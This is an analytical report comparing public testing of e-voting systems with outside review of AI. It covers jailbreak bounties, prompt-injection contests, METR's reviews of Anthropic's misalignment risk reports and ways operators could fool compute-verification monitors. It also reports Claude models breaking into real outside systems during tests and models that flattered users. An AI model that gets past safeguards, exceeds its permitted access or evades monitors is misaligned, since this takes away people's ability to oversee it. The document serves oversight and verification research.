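Pierrick Gaudry, who later helped to find the secrecy flaw in the Swiss system, needed about 21 minutes to break the encryption of Moscow's internet voting system. Gaudry and Golovnev (2019) explain in *Breaking the Encryption Scheme of the Moscow Internet Voting System* that the city encrypted each vote in three layers, but with keys of less than 256 bits. Free software on an ordinary computer recovered the three keys in 425, 507 and 314 seconds. The extra layers added little security because an attacker can break each key separately,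 so the times add up instead of multiplying.

The city switched to a single 1,024-bit key, and Alexander Golovnev found that the new version still leaked information. In an example with small numbers, dividing squares by 23 leaves only half of the numbers from 1 to 22 as remainders. The number 3 is in this group because 7² leaves 3, but 5 is not. The system multiplied each candidate's number by a random disguise that was always in the group, and multiplying by such a number never changes whether the result belongs to the group. With the disguise 8, candidate 3 becomes 1 and candidate 5 becomes 17 after division by 23. Raising the result to the power 11 and dividing by 23 again leaves 1 for numbers in the group and 22 for the others, so anyone can tell the two votes apart without the key. In a race between two strong candidates, there was about an even chance that only one of their numbers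 would be in the group.

The designers at first denied that this was a threat, then published a fix two days before the election. The public test worked in the narrow sense of finding and fixing faults. But Gaudry and Golovnev considered the lack of a specification and the rushed changes to be the main problems. Without a statement of what the system guaranteed about the count, nobody could test whether it met those guarantees.

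Voters could look up their encrypted ballots in an online record on election day. The city cut off access to that record a few hours after publishing the decryption key, but journalists at Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, had saved a copy and decrypted 9,810 ballots. In one district, fewer than 100 votes separated the two leading candidates. Even Ella Pamfilova, the head of Russia's Central Election Commission, voiced concern and opposed extending the experiment to the whole country in the coming years.

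Russia has expanded online voting, although critics say that nobody can check the count. In the 2021 parliamentary election, online votes added overnight reversed the leads of Communist candidates in Moscow, according to Világgazdaság's *A Kreml várakozásait is felülmúlta Putyin pártja* (2026). By September 2026, 48.4 million of Russia's 111 million voters could vote online. Riddle's *Why Russia's electronic voting system threatens electoral integrity worldwide* reports that more than 95 per cent of those who voted in Moscow in autumn 2024 did so electronically, largely because it was the default. High use therefore doesn't show that voters trust a system.

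Meduza's *Russia's elections weren't always this dishonest* (2026) describes many voters as increasingly sceptical of both polling stations and online voting because they expected faked results either way. Distrust on that scale has causes far beyond software, so meeting all five conditions might not have overcome it.

### Canberra: what open code cannot supply

Three-quarters of voters in the Australian Capital Territory, the region around Canberra, use polling-station computers that keep no paper record. In 2020 the territory let outsiders read the code only under a strict secrecy agreement. In March 2024 it published the code for that October's election. Culnane, Conway and colleagues soon found that the system did not keep votes secret, although the territory's law requires it to (*Security analysis of the Australian Capital Territory's eVACS*, 2024).

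The commission publishes every vote with a number that is meant to look random, and sorts the votes by that number to hide the order in which people voted. The program that made the numbers had only about 537 million effective starting points, which a home computer can try in a few minutes. The starting point that reproduces the published numbers also reveals the order. The researchers recovered the order for almost all the electronic votes of 2020. Anyone who had noted who voted third at a polling station could then look up that person's vote.

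One of the researchers, Ty Wilson-Brown, had reported the underlying problem in 2018. The authorities tried to fix it without acknowledging it publicly. The fix did not work, but the secrecy agreement kept outsiders from finding that out for four years. The team also found that the voting terminals did not check whether they were connected to the right server. The commission released repaired software in September 2024, a month before the election.

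This is the strongest of the four cases for open code, but it also shows its limits. Nobody can restore the secrecy of the 2020 votes. The researchers could not test the repairs thoroughly because the published code lacked parts needed to run it. Most importantly, the machines still produce no evidence that they recorded votes correctly, so the researchers concluded that the territory should not use them. Cryptographers and the German court agree about machines of this kind.

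### How many votes depend on the experts?

Citizens can work out for themselves how much a result depends on expert checks. In the worst case, every electronic vote was cast for the losing side but counted for the winner. If electronic votes are a share *s* of all votes, correcting this would reduce the winner's lead by 2*s*. If the lead is larger than that, even a loser who believes none of the electronic votes has no reason to contest the result over them.

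If 1 per cent of votes are electronic, altering all of them cannot overturn a lead of more than 2 percentage points. The Swiss law on electronic identity passed in 2025 with 50.4 per cent, a lead of 0.8 points, so altering electronic votes equal to 0.4 per cent of the total could in theory have decided it. In Neuchâtel, where about a fifth of the votes in November 2026 were electronic, a cantonal result would need a lead of about 40 points to be equally safe. The national ceiling of 10 per cent of the electorate offers little protection in a close vote, because a fifth of all votes would be electronic if everyone admitted to e-voting used it and overall turnout was 50 per cent.

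The calculation assumes an honest paper count, but it requires no cryptography. Any voter could do it if their canton printed the number of electronic votes beside each result.

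## Which AI systems have been opened to public attack or outside review, and with what result?

AI companies now use most of the methods that Swiss law requires for e-voting: bounties, public contests, published software and review by outside experts. In the contests with published results, someone nearly always got past the safeguards. Outside experts have reviewed bigger questions, such as how much AI is speeding up its own development, but the companies keep much of the evidence secret.

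### Paying people to get past a safety filter

Companies train chatbots to refuse to help with dangerous tasks, such as making a chemical weapon, and some add separate filters that check both questions and answers. A jailbreak is a way of getting an answer anyway. A universal jailbreak works on every forbidden question, so it is far more useful to an attacker than one that works on a single question.

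Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, first tested a new filter through a private bounty. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the filter also blocked many harmless requests. Anthropic revised it and let the public attack the new version from 3 to 10 February 2025, in a challenge with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 participants passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

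The version of the filter that seemed almost unbreakable in the private test was too strict for ordinary customers. The practical version was broken after a week.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, chose a closed format. Its *Agent bio bug bounty call* (2025) invited known testers and vetted other applicants. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. OpenAI offered a similar bounty for GPT-5, but does not seem to have published how many people took part in either programme or whether anyone won.

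A company has good reason to keep a working method secret, because someone could use it to get help with a biological weapon before the company fixed the filter. That doesn't justify withholding the number of participants, the hours they spent and how many succeeded. Anthropic published such figures for its challenge. Without them, the public can't tell whether a filter withstood a serious attack or hardly anyone tried to break it.

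### Competitions with thousands of attackers

Gray Swan, an American AI security company, ran a larger contest with the UK government's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Participants tried to make AI agents break their rules, for example by revealing private data. Agents are models that can use tools such as email or a payment system. When the organisers later replayed strong attacks on 19 models, nearly all the models broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 tries, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Larger or more capable models were not reliably safer.

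A later contest tested AI agents against instructions hidden in material they read while working, such as web pages. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reported that attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for the most resistant to 8.5 per cent for the least.

| Programme | Who could take part | Money | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
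| Anthropic, private bounty | Invited testers | Up to $15,000 | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Anyone | $55,000 paid | Four people passed all levels |
| OpenAI, from July 2025 | Vetted testers under a secrecy agreement | Up to $25,000 | Apparently none |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Anyone; nearly 2,000 took part | $171,800 in prizes | 1.8 million attempts, over 60,000 successes |
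| Gray Swan, hidden instructions | Public contest; 464 took part | Prizes | 272,000 attempts, 8,648 successes |

Swiss Post's counts of blocked attacks show very little. The contest figures are more useful because they include successes and allow comparisons between models. In both Gray Swan contests, about 3 attempts in 100 succeeded. An attacker who can keep trying has much better odds than that suggests. If each attempt has a 3 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, at least one in 100 will succeed with probability

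1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95

Even at the most resistant model's rate of 0.5 per cent, the probability is about 39 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures and reuse what works, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

### Software that a phone can check

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the closest AI counterpart to Swiss source disclosure. Its servers handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple promises that they use a person's data only to answer the request, then delete it, and that even Apple's staff cannot see it.

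In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024), Apple published a security guide, the source code of some components and a tool for running the server software on a Mac. It offered up to $1 million for an attack that runs an intruder's code on the servers with full privileges, and $250,000 for a way to reach users' requests. Apple does not seem to have published how many reports it received or rewards it paid.

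Apple also publishes the server software images in a log that it cannot change without detection. Before sending a request, a phone requires cryptographic proof that the server is running software from that log. Swiss cantons deal with the same problem by having a specialist watch the installation. Apple's method repeats the check for each request, although the user has to trust the phone and the server's chips. The method covers only what happens to the data, so a researcher could confirm every promise Apple makes about privacy without learning whether the model's answers are safe or true.

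### Reviewers who see what the public cannot

People can attack a filter through a website, but they can't test a company's claims about unreleased models or about how its staff use AI. Companies have let in a few outside experts to examine those claims.

In August 2025 the competitors Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with some safety filters relaxed and published the results at the same time, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The companies found no serious misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's makers intend, but some OpenAI models helped with simulated misuse, and Anthropic's Claude models often flattered users. Anthropic later cut off OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use that both companies described as unrelated to the tests.

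Since then METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, has become the most prominent outside reviewer. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, this nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has also published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

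| Published in 2026 | Subject | What METR saw | Its conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Danger from AI that automates research | Anthropic's February report and some non-public material | Risk very low, but the report did not establish this |
| 20 October | Danger from misaligned models | Anthropic's internal August report | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
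| 5 November | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | Models improving about twice as fast as before |
| 5 November | Danger from AI that automates research | The private August report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

In the May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to reveal much about risk. It would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

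#### The October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered February to July. It rated the risk from misaligned models "low", up from "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, reviewed that part in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), working only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing. The researchers agreed that the risk was low, but called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

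The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an expert could not have reached that judgment from the public report.

#### The November assessment

For the larger study, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included some 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, and forecasts. They did not use the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

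Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is that Anthropic's combined score on many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's help with the research caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up, but it could not publish much of its basis for that guess.

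Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible research bottlenecks. It told readers that they had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

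Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. That is a serious argument if AI progress is dangerous, but a company protecting only its profits would also make it, and readers who can't see the evidence can't tell which motive decided a given redaction.

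METR's access still let it correct the public record. Anthropic said in its August report that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

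The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed in current models.

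#### How independent is the reviewer?

Midway through the November study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the question. Swiss Post cannot withdraw a topic in this way, because the Federal Chancellery decides what the examiners look at.

METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a role with Anthropic, received a job offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

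Two months earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The point about authority is hard to rebut, since no law requires Anthropic to give METR access or act on its findings. But the reviews are some evidence that METR is independent, because it publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and its wording misleadingly reassuring.

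Anthropic changed its terms in October. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish without approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Only METR has these rights so far. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a lower tier of evaluators, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, who still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

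The November study began before this arrangement. If Anthropic keeps to the narrower grounds for redaction, METR should be able to publish more of its evidence next time. Staffing may be the tighter limit. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

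#### What preparing for a review turned up

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to it. Anthropic found the incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts.

That search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, and that they contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. METR did not discover the fourth incident, but Anthropic might have overlooked it for longer without a reviewer to prepare for.

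### Protection for people nobody invited

All these programmes let a company choose the target, the testers or the terms. Outsiders found the Swiss flaws of 2019 by examining the system without the owner's permission. AI researchers who do the same can lose their accounts or face legal threats, because companies' terms of use often forbid such testing.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. Companies would also stop suspending these testers' accounts, and could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support.

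*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a second paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes at each company that accept reports of any kind of flaw, and a shared system for passing reports on. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a tester who tells only one company leaves the rest exposed, as happened for a time with the voting software that Scytl sold in both Switzerland and Australia.

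Governments and companies have responded to calls for such protection in different ways:

- The US Copyright Office declined in October 2024 to recommend an exemption from copyright law for people who bypass technical locks to study AI models.
- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies sign voluntarily, includes a promise not to take legal action against outside evaluators who meet certain conditions.
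- HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, published a standard promise of protection for AI testers in January 2026, which its customers can adopt.

Neither promise gives testers the protection that Article 12 of the Swiss ordinance gives people who publish flaws in the voting code. A voluntary promise binds only the companies that make it, and they can usually withdraw it. There does not yet seem to be a shared system for passing reports between all the major AI companies.

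### Do people trust AI more when outsiders have checked it?

Surveys suggest people like the idea of outside checks. For *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. Three in four said they would be more willing to trust AI systems that had safeguards such as monitoring for accuracy, independent ethics reviews or certification. The question was hypothetical and grouped several measures together, so the result can't show how much an audit alone would affect trust.

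In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed another 302, chosen to match the census, about a label certifying that auditors had examined an AI system. The label significantly increased people's trust in the AI and their willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. It eased worries about privacy more than worries about how well the AI worked.

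A label shows only that a system passed. METR's reviewers accept a company's conclusion while criticising its evidence, and someone usually wins a jailbreak contest by getting past the system's safeguards. No published experiment seems to have tested how people respond to news of such weaknesses. The British experiment on e-voting proposals suggests that it could reduce trust at first.

### When AI does the checking

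AI may now add to the few checkers who can find flaws in cryptography. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers, with results found by an unreleased Claude model. One paper describes a new attack and three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Earlier that month, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents guided by experts had found two weaknesses in an old form of RSA encryption in only weeks.

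A computer checked Anthropic's proofs in a language called Lean, so nobody has to trust the model or the company to know that they are valid. Experts still had to work out what the attack meant in practice. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break the American standards, though the panel expected the attack to improve.

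A computer-checked proof alone would not have caught the flaw in the 2019 shuffle, because the theorem was correct but the Swiss software did not meet its conditions. An AI tool that analyzed both the code and the theorem might have detected the mismatch, and anyone could have run it many times at little cost. If everyone used the same model, however, they would all miss the same flaws, so a thousand clean results would be little better evidence than one.

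Access to these tools is also unequal. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. So the organisations that outsiders most want to check also have the strongest automated checkers. Anthropic's August report includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Such a review may catch mistakes, but it can't count as an independent opinion.

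AI can also overwhelm the people who receive reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg described receiving a large number of poor reports, many of them written with AI. Yet other researchers had recently used AI tools to find dozens of real faults in curl. The quality of the reports depended largely on whether a competent person had checked the AI's output before sending it.

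The November results came four months after Swiss Post's 2026 intrusion test, so they cannot have affected it. AI tools already available may have contributed to that year's rise in reports, but Swiss Post had also given some testers more access, and the totals don't show how much either contributed. The lattice attack does not threaten the Swiss system's encryption, which relies on a different mathematical problem.

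Unpublished findings about current encryption methods might affect the encryption that protects Swiss votes. In early December, US officials urged a faster move to new encryption because of these findings, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Outside cryptographers cannot judge whether Swiss votes are affected until someone publishes the findings.

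## What would AI oversight have to open to gain the same benefit?

Outsiders could check three parts of AI oversight: the tools for verifying whether a company or country is following a rule, the AI models and their safeguards, and the decisions of the oversight body. AI companies have mostly invited the public to attack their models. The Swiss method would suit the verification tools better, because an outsider who breaks one can prove it to everybody.

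### Tools that check whether a rule is kept

Many proposals would limit how much computing power companies spend on developing more capable AI. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly all of them, except those that would switch off the chips, depend on auditing how companies use their computing power. Otherwise a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

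One candidate tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone check that a claim is true without seeing the data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a particular model produced an answer, that a company carried out each training step as declared, or that the training had a certain property. A false proof that passes the check shows that the tool is broken, whoever produced it. Lewis and colleagues settled their dispute with Scytl this way in 2019, using forged files that anyone could load.

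Openness helps less when a tool depends on something outsiders cannot inspect. In attestation, for example, a chip issues a signed statement about the software it is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that users must then trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and that the method gives limited protection against physical attacks. Publishing the software would not expose a weakness built into the chip. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, suggests that rival countries each run the same check on their own hardware and compare results, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

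Sensors provide evidence from outside the chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current drawn by an AI chip for 23.4 hours and fitted a monitor to recordings of permitted work, either idling or inference (running a finished model to answer requests). The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. But if the operator secretly trains a model while recording the "permitted" work, the monitor can miss later training. Outsiders would therefore have to examine both the monitor's software and how the operator makes that recording.

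Inspection logs are the least like a shuffle proof. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), companies log every job on their chips and publish a breakdown about every two weeks, which an outside auditor verifies. The auditor can show that the logged hours do not add up, but it is harder to refute a company that labels a project as safety research when the project also makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot precisely define the boundary between safety and capabilities research.

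### Models and their safeguards

No company offers a proof that its chatbot is safe, so testers have no proof to try to forge. A jailbreak shows that a safeguard failed against one method. Contestants have broken nearly every model they have tested, so a regulator learns little from another success without knowing how much effort it took.

Outsiders can refute narrower claims. If a company claims that no single method gets its model to answer every question on a list, one working method proves it wrong, as happened in Anthropic's public challenge. A company could also claim a maximum success rate for attacks. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, 3,000 independent attempts would all fail about 5 per cent of the time (0.999^3000), so 3,000 failures would be fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. But attackers change their methods as they learn, so the figure would apply only to attempts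 like those already made.

A precise claim may still not address the danger. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if inspectors confirm that a model scores below some level on a risk test, someone must still show that the rule setting that level addresses the actual concern. An audit's conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks if the model, its surrounding software or its users' behaviour changes, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

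Verification tools could show that the model answering the public is the one outsiders tested. Participants in the AViD workshop thought current methods could do this, for example by recomputing a sample of answers. Zero-knowledge proofs will take longer to become practical for the largest models because they require so much computation, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them. Both methods would show that a test result applies to the product in use, but not that the product is safe.

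### The overseer's own decisions

No public test covered the USB sticks that failed in Basel-Stadt. A sound tool for checking AI could fail in a similar way if staff installed a sensor badly or ignored an alarm.

They would also have to interpret ambiguous alarms. Cankaya points out that a mismatch between the declared and measured work could come from cheating, a random hardware error or a fault in the checking software. Operators have little to fear from cheating if they can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement will collapse if the overseer treats every bug as a violation. Both sides therefore need to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches. The Swiss examiners wanted the same for disagreements between control components.

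How much uncertainty to accept is a political question. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical expert. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much of that uncertainty a government was prepared to accept.

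An AI overseer could publish its rules in advance, the reasons for its decisions, the number of mismatches it excused, and its staff's conflicts of interest. It could also run unannounced drills, in which someone plants a violation, and publish whether the staff noticed. Without knowing any cryptography, journalists, opposition politicians and rival companies could check whether officials answered a warning by the deadline. Citizens could follow this part of AI oversight most easily, much as they can watch paper ballots being counted.

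### The five conditions applied

| Condition | Verification tools | Models and safeguards | Overseer's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to read, test and publish | Possible for checking programs and sensor designs, harder for chips | Possible for public models, with delays for dangerous methods | Possible for rules and reasons, not for all the evidence |
| Self-chosen checkers | Anyone with the program and test records | Anyone with access, if the terms of use protect testers | Anyone who can read the record |
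| Demonstrable failure | Yes, with a false record that passes | Only for narrow claims | For a missed deadline or broken rule, not for a poor judgment |
| Authority obliged to act | A body that can suspend the tool | Today, usually the company itself | A court, parliament or second regulator |
| Public record | Flaws, repairs and affected results | Attempts, hours, access and successes | Decisions, dissents and excused mismatches |

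Opening only the tools would leave out whether the rule is any good and whether anyone enforces it.

### A worked example: no training above a limit

Suppose that a regulator forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, meaning single calculations such as a multiplication. The European Union's AI Act uses roughly that level to identify models that pose systemic risk, but it relies on companies' own reports. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a tool that could check such reports:

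1. Before training, the company publishes hashes that commit it to a model design, a starting point and a set of data, without revealing them.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of the intermediate results. A device that the auditor owns, called a network tap, separately records hashes of the data passing between machines.
3. When the company can no longer change its record, the auditor reveals which steps to check. The auditor committed to that choice before training began.
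4. The company reruns those steps and produces zero-knowledge proofs that the results match the record. The proofs include a running total of operations, which must stay below the limit.

The main ways of under-reporting can be detected. A larger model would not match the design the company had committed to. If the company trained for extra steps, the tap would record more exchanges between machines than the company had declared. If it used ten times the declared data, nine in ten random checks would fail, so two checks would catch it with probability 1 − 0.1², or 99 per cent.

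Random checks catch widespread cheating much better than isolated cheating. If 1 per cent of the steps are false, the chance that 1,000 checks all miss them is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent. A single false step in a run of a million steps would go undetected by the same number of checks 999 times out of 1,000. This hardly matters for a limit on total computing, because one step adds almost nothing to the total, but it could matter for a ban on certain training data.

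Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems with the design and estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. The riskiest problem is proving the part of training that calculates how to adjust the model. Nobody has yet done this for a complete language model in the arithmetic that chips use. The team expects the tool to add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training.

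#### What to publish and what to keep secret

The regulator would publish the program that checks the proofs, which is the same for every model and contains no company secrets. It would also publish the design of the tap, the rules for counting operations, known flaws, and sample records that outsiders could use to try out the program.

The company's model design, data and finished model would stay secret, although outsiders could infer the model's approximate size. The auditor would also keep its choice of steps to check secret until the record was final, because a company that knew which steps would be checked could cheat in the others. The code could still be open, since everyone could see how the auditor chooses the steps and verify afterwards that it did not change its choice.

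#### What would win the bounty

The top reward would go to anyone who got the published checker to accept a complete record for a training run that had broken the limit. In a small contest with a limit of 100 units, an entrant might submit a record showing 96 units, along with the actual model, data and program. If anyone could rerun the training and count 120 units, the judges would not have to decide whose expert to believe.

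Unlike the Swiss intrusion tests, this contest has to test for cheating by the operator, so entrants should control a small group of real machines with the auditor's tap attached. People who only read the documents should also be able to win by submitting forged files.

The proposal suggests where entrants could look for weaknesses. The tap cannot see data moving between chips inside one machine, so an entrant could try to hide extra work there. An entrant could also try to pass off deliberate changes as hardware errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 unnoticed errors in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, and no established test can tell the two apart. A trapdoor in the commitments, like the one in sVote, could let a company substitute a smaller model afterwards.

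Smaller rewards would cover proofs that leak a company's secrets, honest runs that the checker rejects, and unclear passages in the specification.

#### Work that nobody declared

Even a perfect proof covers only the training that a company declares. To show that a data centre did nothing else, the auditor must account for the rest of its computing. Power meters can help, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that a meter alone cannot confirm that the declared work ran. The operator could waste electricity on purpose, then later redirect that power to hidden work.

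Say that the data centre can perform 10^26 operations a month, and the auditor cannot explain 6 per cent of them. That is the margin of error that Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could reach for a company's whole computing budget. The unexplained part is 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the limit. After two months it is 1.2 × 10^25, enough for a secret run above the limit. To rule that out for a year, the unexplained share would have to stay below

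10^25 ÷ (12 × 10^26) ≈ 0.8 per cent

This is a worst case, because it assumes that the operator uses every unexplained operation for one run. A regulator could start with a simpler rule that bans training in certain data centres. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers this technically easier than enforcing a limit, but it would also stop training that a limit would allow.

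#### Who could halt its use

A body that did not build the tool should decide how serious a winning forgery is. It would need legal power to suspend the tool and withdraw any results the flaw affected. The Federal Chancellery has such power over Swiss e-voting, and voters there can return to paper ballots.

An AI regulator also needs a substitute to use while its main checks are being repaired, or it will have to choose between checking nothing and closing the data centre. Baker and colleagues propose several independent layers of verification, including staff interviews and whistleblower protection, which need little new technology. A regulator could rely on these during repairs, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

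With stored records, auditors could recheck old runs using the repaired program. This would take more storage than the basic design, which keeps only the most recent results. The regulator would have to require companies to keep enough material to repeat a whole run exactly.

### Would openness help cheats?

Keeping a tool's design secret would hinder independent critics more than the most capable cheats. People who know how a tool works can look for ways around it, but a government or large company could build a copy of the system and practise on it in secret, as Cankaya notes.

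The objection is stronger for sensors that recognise patterns. If the overseer published the software of a monitor like Kimpson's, an operator could adjust hidden training until it no longer set off the alarm. The overseer could keep some detection methods secret, but should not ask the public to trust a result that rests on them alone. Cankaya also suggests keeping records to examine later, so that a cheating operator would have to evade methods that do not exist yet.

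A working attack on an AI model can be dangerous in itself. Swiss Post's 90-day waiting period depends on a repair being possible, but a jailbreak may keep working on other companies' models for much longer. Companies could share the method only with those who need it to make repairs and still publish the contest's figures.

More inspection can also expose more secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a network-tap design in which the verifier receives only hashes and the operator can confirm that the device sends nothing else. Outsiders could try to make the device leak secrets, as well as try to cheat without being caught.

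### Changing systems and scarce checkers

A yearly examination cannot keep up with models that change every month. Verification tools are easier to keep up with because the same checking program can serve many models, though it would still need changes for new chips and training methods. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues does not yet cover reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, or models that send each piece of text to a few specialised parts, though both are now common.

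Each test result should be labeled with the version it covers and expire when that version changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining regular in-depth audits with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after a major release or serious incident. Continuous checking costs more than a yearly contest, but a contest on last year's model would mislead the public about the current one.

Few people can do this work, because AI verification combines cryptography with chip design and machine learning. A bounty alone will not train people or give them a steady income. Governments could fund several teams with different skills to attack the same tool, and publish its design while it is still easy to change. Cankaya has published a draft in this way and asked experts to point out its mistakes.

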